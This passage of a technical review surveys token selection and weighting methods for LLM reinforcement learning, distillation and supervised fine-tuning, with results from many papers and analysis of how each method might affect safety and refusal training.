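The largest gain, 11.04 points for the 32B model on AIME 2025, amounts to about three more problems out of 30. The 8B model's score was about the same. All three models wrote longer solutions, which may explain some of the larger models' gains, although the 8B model's solutions grew by 37% with little benefit.

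The 8B model performed about the same whether it was trained on 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens that the 20% setting leaves out caused a substantial decline. The decline was smaller in the GMTS experiments on a 1.5B model, where training on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy still produced about four fifths of the improvement.

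Training on only the top fifth of tokens also improved the 32B model's results on coding questions, even though the model was trained on math problems. Llama-3.1-8B benefited too, but it first needed supervised training on 10,000 solutions from a Qwen model. Wang and colleagues consider the Llama result less convincing because the model's AIME scores stayed very low.

They suggest that training on the top fifth of tokens works by encouraging exploration, because it kept average entropy higher than training on 10%, 50% or all of them. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) casts some doubt on this explanation. Across six training objectives, average entropy didn't consistently track reasoning performance, and failed solutions had higher entropy than successful ones.

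*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* gives a different reason why uncertain tokens might matter. Learning whether an answer was correct can change our estimate of which token the model wrote at a given position. The average size of this change, measured by KL divergence, can't exceed the entropy at that position. With two candidate tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means the less likely one appears about once in 770 attempts, so the choice between them can rarely separate right answers from wrong ones. A choice at a high-entropy position can matter, but doesn't always. The paper therefore replaces the hard cut-off with continuous weights.

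### A random fifth and other selection rules

Gains from training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens are stronger evidence for selecting by entropy if a random fifth does worse. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compares the two on Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 34.39% with all tokens, 33.70% with a random fifth and 34.35% with the most uncertain fifth. These differences are within the variation between runs. However, the most uncertain fifth did best of the three on the easier MATH benchmark, at 74.41%, but scored only 1.84% on AIME, compared with 8.12% for a random fifth.

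At this model size, the fact that training on a fifth of the tokens works is mainly evidence of redundancy among tokens. Wang and colleagues also saw no clear advantage from entropy selection at 8B, so the comparison doesn't settle whether it beats a random fifth at 32B.

The same study also selected tokens by attention entropy. A transformer weights the earlier tokens when it produces each new one, and attention entropy measures how widely it spreads those weights. It correlates only weakly with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19). Training on the fifth of tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable but reached only 31.72%. Training on the fifth with the most diffuse attention collapsed in five of eight runs, in which the model wrote very short answers or its reasoning degenerated.

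The three surviving runs averaged 12.31% on AIME, more than double the full-training score. That average excludes the failed runs, so it doesn't represent what a developer could expect. It suggests, however, that the selected tokens contain a useful signal that training can't reliably use without the other tokens. Keeping every token and gradually moving weight from concentrated to diffuse attention gave an average of 37.15% across four benchmarks and three runs.

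*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that entropy picks out the wrong tokens. At the start of GRPO training on Qwen3-14B, the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability often included "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps". The 1% with the highest entropy were mostly function words, formatting and terms such as "sqrt".

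This may be compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that "wait" and "however" are among the high-entropy words, because a word can have high average entropy without appearing often at the most uncertain positions. Wang and colleagues averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences in text from a finished reasoning model, while Huang and colleagues examined extreme positions in a base model's text.

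GRPO caused exploratory words such as "wait" to appear mainly where the model already gave them a high probability. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that stops training from eliminating plausible but unlikely tokens. It applies only to tokens in poorly scored responses whose probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch, and it excludes tokens less than 2% as likely as the top candidate.

With one update per batch, this raised the 14B model's average accuracy to 60.17%, compared with 57.43% for GRPO. Applying the penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy didn't help. Both versions trained on every token, so the experiment supports protecting unlikely alternatives but doesn't measure how much the model learns from them.

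Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine the two quantities in a relative surprisal index:

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t = 1 - \frac{-\log p(y_t)}{H_t}$$

The index is zero when a token is exactly as surprising as the average under the model's prediction, close to 1 when it is highly predictable, and negative when it is more surprising than average. In the earlier refusal example, the prediction after "I" has an entropy of 1.04, so "can't" scores −0.33 and "can" scores 0.33. After "I can't help with", where the model gives "that" a probability of 0.98, "this" scores about −39.

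For a 7B model, Lv and colleagues kept tokens with scores from −6 to 0.8. This range excludes the token "this" because it is too surprising. When there are only two candidate tokens, the range also excludes the likelier one if its probability is above about 0.98.

With the index, average accuracy rose from 12.15% under GRPO to 14.25% for a 1.5B model, from 18.53% to 21.83% for a 3B model, and from 29.05% to 31.24% for a 7B model. Training on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy gave 11.64%, 17.86% and 29.88%. The index's upper limit was different for each model. With a common limit of 0.9, its gains over GRPO were 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08 percentage points. Each model's limit was the best of three tried on the same benchmarks, and the experiments used one random seed, so the advantage may be smaller on new problems.

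### How many updates each batch receives

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tries to reconcile two apparently opposite recommendations. Wang and colleagues trained on uncertain positions, where unlikely tokens are common, while Yang, Luo and colleagues reduced the influence of unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues made 16 updates on each batch of generated text, and Yang, Luo and colleagues made two.

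The first update is on-policy because the current model wrote the text. Later updates are increasingly off-policy because the model has changed since then, and clipping removes more tokens from them.

Unlikely tokens tend to reach the clipping limit first. Suppose earlier updates raise a token's logit by 0.3. A probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.0135, or 1.35 times its old value, while a probability of 0.90 would rise to 0.92, or 1.03 times its old value. Wang and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28, so the unlikely token would stop contributing to the gradient if its advantage were positive, while the likely one would continue.

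The paper describes a token's effective push on its own logit as

$$G_t = (1-p_t)\,r_t A_t\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{not clipped}]$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability when the model wrote it and $r_t$, as before, is its current probability divided by $p_t$. For small updates, the variance of $r_t$ is approximately proportional to $(1-p_t)^2$, and measurements gave an exponent of 1.90, close to the predicted 2. With few updates, the factor $1-p_t$ gives unlikely tokens the most influence. With many, clipping removes more of them and likely tokens can take over. The researchers observed this reversal in the gradient norms of a 7B Qwen2.5 model.

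By this account, reducing the influence of unlikely tokens stabilises training when those tokens dominate it. In Wang and colleagues' setting, clipping has already removed many of the most unstable tokens, so the remaining high-entropy tokens can be useful. The paper tests both recommendations with two and 16 updates. The table shows accuracy, and AR-Lopti combines Yang, Luo and colleagues' two remedies.

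| Task and model | Updates per batch | All tokens, DAPO | Top 20% by entropy | Bottom 80% by entropy | AR-Lopti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 2 | 38.70 | 35.41 | 35.62 | 33.42 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16 | 35.97 | 35.02 | 30.11 | 26.47 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, 3B | 2 | 73.27 | 70.58 | 61.81 | 65.82 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, 3B | 16 | 74.38 | 73.76 | 74.04 | 57.41 |
| Questions about tables, 3B | 2 | 44.33 | 45.00 | 43.17 | 45.50 |
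| Questions about tables, 3B | 16 | 44.00 | 43.50 | 43.00 | 43.33 |
| Questions about tables, 7B | 2 | 68.42 | 64.33 | 67.00 | 68.92 |
| Questions about tables, 7B | 16 | 65.75 | 61.83 | 65.08 | 66.58 |

AR-Lopti lost much of its accuracy on mathematics and puzzles when the number of updates rose, as the account predicts. The evidence on entropy is less consistent. On mathematics, the top fifth of tokens by entropy and the bottom 80% were level with two updates, but the top fifth led by 4.9 points with 16. On the puzzles, the top fifth led by 8.8 points with two updates, but this lead disappeared with 16. Neither recommendation beat training on all tokens in mathematics at either setting, so these experiments don't reproduce the gains that the account explains.

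The number of updates also seems to matter in Huang and colleagues' results. For the 14B model, training on the top fifth of tokens beat GRPO by 4.75 points with eight updates per batch but by only 0.08 with one. With eight updates, GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit scored 56.16% when trained on all tokens, slightly above the 55.88% for the top fifth. The gain from selection could therefore come largely from the clipping settings used with it.

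*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* proposes widening the clipping limits for groups of tokens whose probability ratios vary more. On mathematics problems, this method scored 39.86% with two updates and 38.66% with 16, better than DAPO both times. Clipping also affects the direction of learning. The usual clipped update was similar in size to a single on-policy update on the same text but pointed about 47 degrees away from it.

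### Tokens graded by a teacher

On-policy distillation doesn't have to spread one score over a whole answer, because a teacher grades each token. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, used a version that compares the full predictions at each position:

$$L_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$$

This loss can be large even when the student's entropy is low. Suppose that after "I" a student assigns a probability of 0.98 to "can" and 0.01 each to "can't" and "'ll", while the teacher assigns 0.90 to "can't" and 0.05 to each of the other two. The student's entropy is only 0.11, but the loss is 2.85. The gradient at the logits has a norm of 0.15, whether or not the student generates "can't".

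When the student is confident, a rule based only on entropy treats a token the same way whether or not the teacher agrees. Xu and colleagues estimate that the student is confident and the teacher disagrees on 3 to 15% of tokens. To select these tokens, they multiplied a measure of disagreement by the student's confidence. They then compared training on them with training on tokens sampled in proportion to their entropy. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

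| Teacher and student | All tokens | 50% by entropy | 10% by entropy | 10% by confident disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 76.7 | 78.6 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama, 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

In every pair, training on a tenth of the tokens, chosen for confident disagreement, scored within about a point of training on all of them. So those tokens contain a useful signal, but choosing a tenth by confident disagreement beat choosing a tenth by entropy only in the Qwen3 pair. In that pair, training on half the tokens cut peak memory from 72.0 to 38.1 gigabytes.

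Xu and colleagues then combined uncertainty and disagreement in a score that is high when either is high. With a fifth of the tokens, selecting by this score beat selecting by entropy on MATH-500 in all three pairs, by 3.5, 0.6 and 1.8 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the combined method always took the highest-scoring tokens, while the entropy method sampled tokens with probability proportional to their entropy.

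Confident disagreements mattered more in a travel-planning task, where one mistaken booking can spoil the plan. A 1.7B student trained on the fifth of tokens with the most confident disagreement scored 12.6% with a 14B teacher and 13.6% with a 32B teacher. The student scored 11.7% and 12.8% when trained on all tokens, and 11.6% and 12.7% when trained on a fifth selected by entropy.

Individually small updates can also have a large combined effect. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, studied why distilled students often improve on their first attempt but gain much less when allowed many attempts. They used a cheaper form of distillation in which the teacher grades only the token the student wrote. To a first approximation, the resulting change in entropy at that position is

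$$\Delta H \approx \eta A_y D_y$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_y$ is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's, and $D_y$ depends only on the student's prediction. Reinforcing a token that is already likely concentrates the prediction and lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely one can raise it.

Yang, Dai and colleagues added up the measured entropy changes during training and found that the largest total loss of entropy came from tokens where teacher and student nearly agreed. Each update on these tokens had little effect, but there were so many that together they outweighed the fewer updates where the two strongly disagreed. A smaller share of the entropy loss came from tokens to which the student gave much more probability than the teacher did.

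Their remedy weakens updates that lower entropy, multiplying each by

$$w_y = \frac{|p_{\text{teacher}}-p_{\text{student}}|}{p_{\text{teacher}}+p_{\text{student}}}$$

If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the update keeps only 2.7% of its strength, but if they are 0.05 and 0.98, it keeps 90%. For a 4B student on AIME 2024, scaling updates this way raised first-attempt accuracy from 54.6% to 56.7% and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 78.7% to 83.3%. Masking every update that lowered entropy gave 52.1% on the first attempt and 82.0% within 16. The masked updates therefore helped the student answer correctly on the first attempt, even though they reduced the variety of its solutions. Which tokens seem important depends partly on whether a developer measures first-attempt accuracy or success within 16 attempts.

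### From correct answers to safe conduct

The rewards and benchmarks in these experiments concern correct answers or successful plans, not safe conduct. The results would carry over to safety training only if the selection rule kept the tokens that determine whether a response is safe. Entropy selection can discard these tokens. With the 0.672 cut-off from the mathematical text, it would keep the token after "I" in the original refusal example, where the entropy is 1.04, but discard it in the distillation example, where the entropy is 0.11.

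The model would also have to produce both safe and unsafe responses during training. If it can refuse only by generating "can't", and that token has a probability of 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no refusal. When all eight receive the same bad score, every advantage is zero, so selecting tokens can't create a signal. A safer teacher model could correct the model directly, but the model would then depend on the teacher refusing in the right cases.

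A safety reward is also harder to check than a mathematical answer. If a judge rewards apologetic wording, for example, training on fewer tokens could strengthen that wording without making the model safer. A direct test would use the same safety reward in separate runs that train on all tokens, the highest-entropy fifth and a random fifth, and then compare harmful answers, needless refusals and resistance to attacks. *ShallowDefend* came closest to this test by masking the part of the reply that follows an explicit safety decision, but it chose tokens by role rather than entropy.

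## Weighting the tokens of a fixed training text

Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a fixed text can teach a model words it would almost never generate itself. If every token had equal weight, the model would also learn the text's mistakes, usernames and arbitrary wording. Several groups therefore weight the tokens unequally, though they disagree about which should count most.

### Selecting tokens with a reference model

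Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early method in *RHO-1*. They applied it to continued pretraining, in which a general model keeps learning to predict text from a new collection. Their collection was about 14 billion tokens of web pages on mathematics. They first trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these pages in the ordinary way and tracked its loss on individual held-out tokens. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of the tokens, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

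Their method, selective language modelling, has three steps. They train a reference model on a small set of high-quality text, use it to compute a loss for every token in the large collection, and then train the main model only on the tokens with the highest excess loss:

$$L_\Delta = L_{\text{main}} - L_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{main}}}$$

Suppose a page contains "12 squared is 144", followed by the username of the person who posted it. With invented probabilities, the two tokens score as follows:

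| Token | Main model's probability | Reference model's probability | Ordinary loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 2.08 |
| The username | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 6.91 | −0.22 |

The username has three times the ordinary loss, but training on good mathematics doesn't make it easier to predict, so its excess loss is slightly negative. A token that both models predict well has an excess loss close to zero.

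The 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on the 60% of tokens with the highest scores averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 70% of tokens reached 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

Much of this gain probably came from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics that the ordinary run didn't use. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on the web pages themselves and selected tokens by its loss and entropy. With that model, average accuracy on six of the tests rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%, compared with 44.1% with the curated reference. The selection rules also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

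### Masking dangerous knowledge

A mask can also keep a model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed the training signal from tokens about an unwanted subject during pretraining. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a related subject.

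Data filters usually drop whole documents. If a page about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella in one sentence, such a filter must either keep that sentence or drop the whole page. Rathi and Radford instead trained a small classifier to identify individual medical tokens. In one version, they masked the loss on these tokens but left them in place as context. In the other, they also replaced each one with a placeholder, which removed it from the context.

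In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed the prediction of biology text less than document filtering did when both weakened medical prediction equally. This advantage grew with model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders had such high loss on medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

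Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical knowledge makes refusals harder to teach, since the model might no longer recognise the subject. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with a loss mask refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents did worst, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

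They suggest that the filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. In support of this, the filtered models could separate medicine from everything else but were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to refuse one dangerous subject but discuss a related one might therefore find filtering too coarse.

The classifier finds tokens about medicine, which may not be the ones a model learns medicine from. It also mislabeled about 11% of tokens, judged against the reference labels, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold helped but somewhat reduced performance on other subjects.

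### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest weights come from the model's own predictions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by the probability $p$ that the model gives it:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

They call this Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). The stop-gradient operator, sg, tells the training software to treat the weight as a constant. Ordinary training pulls the target token's logit upwards with strength $1-p$, so the weighted loss pulls with strength $p(1-p)$:

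| Probability of the target | Pull in ordinary SFT | Pull in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DFT thus treats a very surprising token much like a nearly certain one. It needs the stop-gradient because, without it, the derivative would include the effect of changing the weight, and training would lower the probability of every target token whose probability is below $1/e$, or about 0.37.

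Wu and colleagues justify the weight by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. If a model gives the target token a probability of 0.01, it would sample that token about once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning on those attempts would give the SFT gradient if each match with the target earned a reward of 100, or $1/p$ for a token with probability $p$. They argue that these large rewards for rare matches make the model overfit. Weighting the token by $p$ makes the reward for every match 1.

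The change had a large effect on accuracy in mathematics. Five models were trained on 100,000 worked solutions, and their accuracy was averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.92% before training, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.00%, 6.33% and 11.02%. SFT sometimes made a model worse. On AIME 2024, it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%.

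The weights have to apply to individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted each solution by the probability of the whole text, accuracy was 15.75%, no better than before training.

DFT did badly when the model needed to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. DFT could have the same problem with refusals. If a model gives "can't" a probability of 0.01, the token's gradient under DFT is a hundredth of its gradient under SFT. With only two candidate tokens, a small, fixed learning rate and no interference from training on other tokens, DFT would need about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise that probability to 0.5.

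The weights also change as the model learns. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process on medical questions. Tokens that started with a high probability became more probable, which increased their weight and raised their probability further, often almost to 1. The probabilities of the tokens that started lowest fell towards zero. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model stops this loop. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that change alone raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points.

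### Training on the tokens that decide an answer

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* uses the outcome test to choose which tokens to train on. Each model solved school mathematics problems by always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers kept the correct solutions. At each position, they replaced the original token with the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution, then repeated this with its third choice. They counted the original token as critical only if both substitutions led to a wrong answer, and masked the loss on all other tokens.

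Usually, fewer than 12% of tokens passed this test. The table gives average accuracy on 11 mathematics benchmarks. The entropy and attention methods selected the same share of tokens as the critical-token method.

| Model | Before training | All tokens | DFT | By entropy | By attention | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
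| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, selecting tokens by entropy and by attention gave almost identical results on every benchmark, and both beat training on all tokens, so part of the gain on that model may come just from training on fewer tokens. The table doesn't include a random selection of tokens, which would test this. Training on critical tokens added another 3.8 points, which is better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. In a separate test on medical exam questions, the method raised accuracy from 46.4% to 49.8% with full fine-tuning, but only from 46.7% to 47.6% with LoRA.

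DFT had little effect here because the model had written the solutions itself. It already gave most of their tokens a high probability, so the weights were nearly equal. DFT's large gains came from training on solutions that the model had not written.

The test checks only one continuation after each substitution, so an unlucky continuation can make a harmless token look critical. Also, where the model is nearly certain of a token, its second and third choices may be nonsense, which can ruin the solution even if the original token wasn't an important decision.

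The definition would need care when applied to refusals. Suppose the model's next most likely alternatives to "can't" are "cannot" and "can". Replacing "can't" with "cannot" still produces a refusal, so the strict test would exclude "can't", even though the choice between "can't" and "can" decides the response. A looser rule that requires only one substitution to fail would include it. In mathematics, the looser rule did slightly worse on Qwen2.5-7B, at 57.2% versus 59.2%.

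### Favouring or suppressing surprising tokens

Other SFT methods use formulas that need no substitutions. In the table, $p$ is the probability of the target token.

| Method | Weight | Tokens that gain influence relative to ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | $(1-p)^\gamma$ | Unlikely ones |
| EAFT | Entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1 | Those where the model is unsure |
| DFT | $p$ | Likely ones |
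| ProFit | 1 if $p$ is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | Likely ones |
| TrimSFT | Highest for moderately favoured tokens | A middle band |

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, introduce TrimSFT. It measures the logit gap $\Delta$, which is the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor, and gives the token a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

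with $m = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$ in the main experiments. A gap of 1.5 means that the target is about 4.5 times as likely as its nearest competitor, and such a token gets the full weight of 1. When the two are equally likely, the weight is 0.17.

In the refusal "I can't help with that.", "can't" has a probability of 0.25 and its competitor "can" has 0.50, so the gap is −0.69 and the weight is 0.02. If the strongest competitor to "help" has a probability of 0.18, the gap is 1.49 and the weight is almost 1. TrimSFT would then train mainly on "help" and almost ignore "can't", the word that makes the reply a refusal.

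Jia and colleagues tested the middle band in mathematics, where it worked well. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.47% with ordinary SFT, 3.27% with focal loss, 29.30% with DFT and 31.77% with TrimSFT. Across six models, the difference between TrimSFT and DFT ranged from −0.15 to 2.47 points, which is small compared with the advantage both had over SFT. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) also favour tokens of medium confidence in *InfoSFT*, and report better results than ordinary SFT and likelihood-based weighting in mathematics and coding, with less loss of earlier abilities.

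TrimSFT reduces the weight of tokens on both sides of the band, but most of the benefit comes from reducing the weight of surprising tokens. Jia and colleagues tested each half separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the band centred at 1. Reducing the weight of only the surprising tokens gave 65.98% on MATH-500, compared with 62.80% for the full method. Reducing the weight of only the well-predicted tokens gave 28.75%, far below ordinary SFT. The full method did best on AIME 2024, but its lead of 4.6 points is between one and two of the 30 problems.

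*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that the best rule depends on the model's prior knowledge of the subject, although the results above seem to favour suppressing surprising tokens. The paper studied a family of losses whose gradient on the target's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary SFT, $\alpha = 1$ gives the same gradient as DFT, and larger values favour likely tokens even more. Prior knowledge was estimated by averaging the probability the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

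| Subject and model | Average probability before training | Ordinary SFT (%) | $\alpha = 1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Text-art puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The puzzles use letters drawn with keyboard characters, which the model had probably hardly ever seen. Almost every correct token was unlikely, so suppressing unlikely tokens left almost nothing to learn from. In mathematics, by contrast, the least likely tenth of tokens caused most of the harm that ordinary SFT did to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and training on only the most likely tenth gave the best results. The model already predicts those tokens well, so they can teach it little new mathematics, and the gain probably comes from making better use of what it knew.

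The closest of these experiments to alignment tests general instruction-following. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same data, once with ordinary SFT and once with $\alpha = 1$. They then compared the two versions of each model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares the quality of two responses. Ordinary SFT gave better results for the smallest model, and $\alpha = 1$ gave better results for the largest. The best token weighting may therefore depend on model size, even when the training data is the same.

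The medical experiment in *PriFT* complicates this account. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, using half of the answer tokens at a time. Average accuracy on three medical tests rose from 31.40% before training to 33.37% after ordinary SFT.

| Half of the tokens used | Chosen by the model in training (%) | Chosen by the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 27.32 | 30.59 |
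| Least likely | 33.78 | 35.68 |
| Highest entropy | 31.04 | 33.91 |
| Lowest entropy | 24.27 | 27.37 |

Training on only the least likely half of the tokens did much better than training on only the most likely half, as one would expect if the model needed new knowledge. Yet weighting every token by the original model's probability, which favours likely tokens, reached 35.81%, about the same as training on the least likely half. A smooth weight still lets moderately unlikely tokens contribute, while keeping only the most likely half removes them. Hard masks and smooth weights may therefore give different results even when both favour the same kind of token.

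### New information and conflict

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* offers a reason for these mixed results. A token may have low probability because the model's prediction is uncertain, in which case the text may supply useful new information. It may also have low probability because the model strongly predicts a different token, in which case the text may be wrong. If the token's probability is the same in both cases, ordinary SFT applies the same gradient to its logit, because that gradient depends only on the token's probability.

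Entropy can separate these cases, so EAFT uses it as a weight, but it can't determine whether the model or the text is right. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Nur-Sultan to Astana in 2022. A model trained on older text may confidently predict "Nur-Sultan", and the correct name in a new document would then look like noise.

Safety training often deliberately uses labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions. A model that is likely to comply with a harmful request may give "can" a probability of 0.98 and "can't" 0.01. EAFT, DFT and TrimSFT would all reduce the weight of "can't" as a doubtful label, although it's the token the developer most wants the model to learn. In mathematics, the same rules protect the model's sound knowledge from errors and arbitrary wording in the training text.

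Deciding which conflicts to learn from requires information from outside the model. Excess loss uses a reference model for this. If a reference trained on good refusals gives "can't" a probability of 0.90, the token's excess loss is 4.50, so selective training would keep it. Some safety methods compare a safe reference with an unsafe one. The critical-token test uses the final answer instead, which requires a reliable way to judge whether that answer is acceptable.

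### What a positive weight cannot do

All the weights in these formulas are zero or positive, so they can strengthen, weaken or remove a token's direct effect on the logits, but they can't make that effect lower the target's logit. If a training answer contains a false statement, such a weight can prevent the model from learning it but can't directly teach the model to avoid it.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* proves this only for the token's direct effect and states that it isn't an impossibility result for training as a whole. Because tokens share parameters, training on other text can still make the false statement less likely. The paper also mentions a method called Forgetting, which applies negative updates to tokens judged harmful.

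Its own method, SCALE, corrects the model after training. The researchers first train a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way and freeze it. They then train small gates that multiply the adapter's contribution by a number $\lambda$, which can differ between tokens and between parts of the model:

$$Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

Here $h$ is the input to one part of the model, $W$ is the original weights, and $\Delta W$ is the change made by the adapter. A $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 weakens what the adapter learned, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses it. On three Qwen models, SCALE averaged 37.84%, 43.60% and 36.57% in mathematics, beating DFT by 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 points.

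The gates are trained to make the model's predictions more certain, without information about which answer is right. The paper's simplified analysis shows that this helps when the model already gives the correct answer the higher probability and does harm when it doesn't. If fine-tuning has raised the probability of "can't" only from 0.01 to 0.30, and "can" still has most of the rest, making the prediction more certain would shift probability back towards "can", so SCALE could undo incomplete safety training.

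### What masking saves

Masking saves little computing by itself, because the model must still read the masked tokens and later tokens still send gradients back to them.

*Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that masking 40% of the tokens for a 22-layer model reduces gradient work by 1.8% and total training time by about 1.2%, because it shortens the gradient calculation only in the output layer. The paper's system, Centrifuge, also discards the gradients that reach masked tokens through attention. With half of the tokens masked, it cut the time for gradient calculation by up to 49.9% and total training time by up to 34.7%. Discarding these gradients changes the update, because the model no longer learns how to process the masked tokens as context. Chai and colleagues found that the model still had the accuracy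 benefits of token filtering.

*Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) reports the same problem for small models that draft text for a larger model to check. Masking tokens gave no meaningful speed-up, so the researchers dropped whole examples instead, which avoids both reading them and calculating their gradients.

Masking scattered tokens saves little computing, but keeping only the opening of a response saves nearly all the computing for that response. A language model's prediction at one position doesn't depend on later tokens, so a developer who trains on only the first five tokens of a refusal can delete the rest or never write it. However, this would not train the model to refuse later in a response, where safety training is already weak.

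Methods for choosing tokens differ in how much extra computation they need. DFT and TrimSFT use predictions that training calculates anyway. PriFT also needs the original model's predictions, and selective language modelling needs a trained reference model to process the entire collection. The critical-token test needs much more computation. For a 200-token solution, it generates 400 continuations. If they average 100 tokens, labelling those 200 tokens requires generating 40,000 new ones. The researchers made this more than 25 times faster on Qwen2.5-7B by generating continuations in parallel, but the model must still generate the same amount of text.

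In claims about data efficiency, trained tokens can also be confused with collected text. Lin and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeekMath, which was trained on 500 billion tokens, after processing 15 billion tokens and training on 10.5 billion of them. Masking excluded the other 4.5 billion. The drop from 500 billion to 15 billion is a real reduction in text, but it can't all be attributed to token selection, because the two models had different starting points and training collections.

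Training two versions of the same model on the same data gives better evidence that token weights can reduce the number of examples needed. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT passed the best final accuracy of ordinary SFT within 10 to 20 steps on most benchmarks. At 256 examples per step, that is at most 5,120 of the 100,000 available. DFT works best when the model already knows the subject, and this model already knew a good deal of mathematics. For unfamiliar behaviour, the same weights could increase the number of examples needed, because the model would learn less from each surprising token.

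More examples don't always help if the model trains on every token. The critical-token study added solutions to 1,334 problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve when it always chose the most likely token but could solve with repeated sampling. With ordinary SFT, the extra solutions raised accuracy on the kind of problem used in training by 1.8 points but lowered the average over all 11 benchmarks by 0.4. When the model trained only on selected tokens, they raised the average from 59.2% to 59.9%.

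## Finding the tokens that decide a preference

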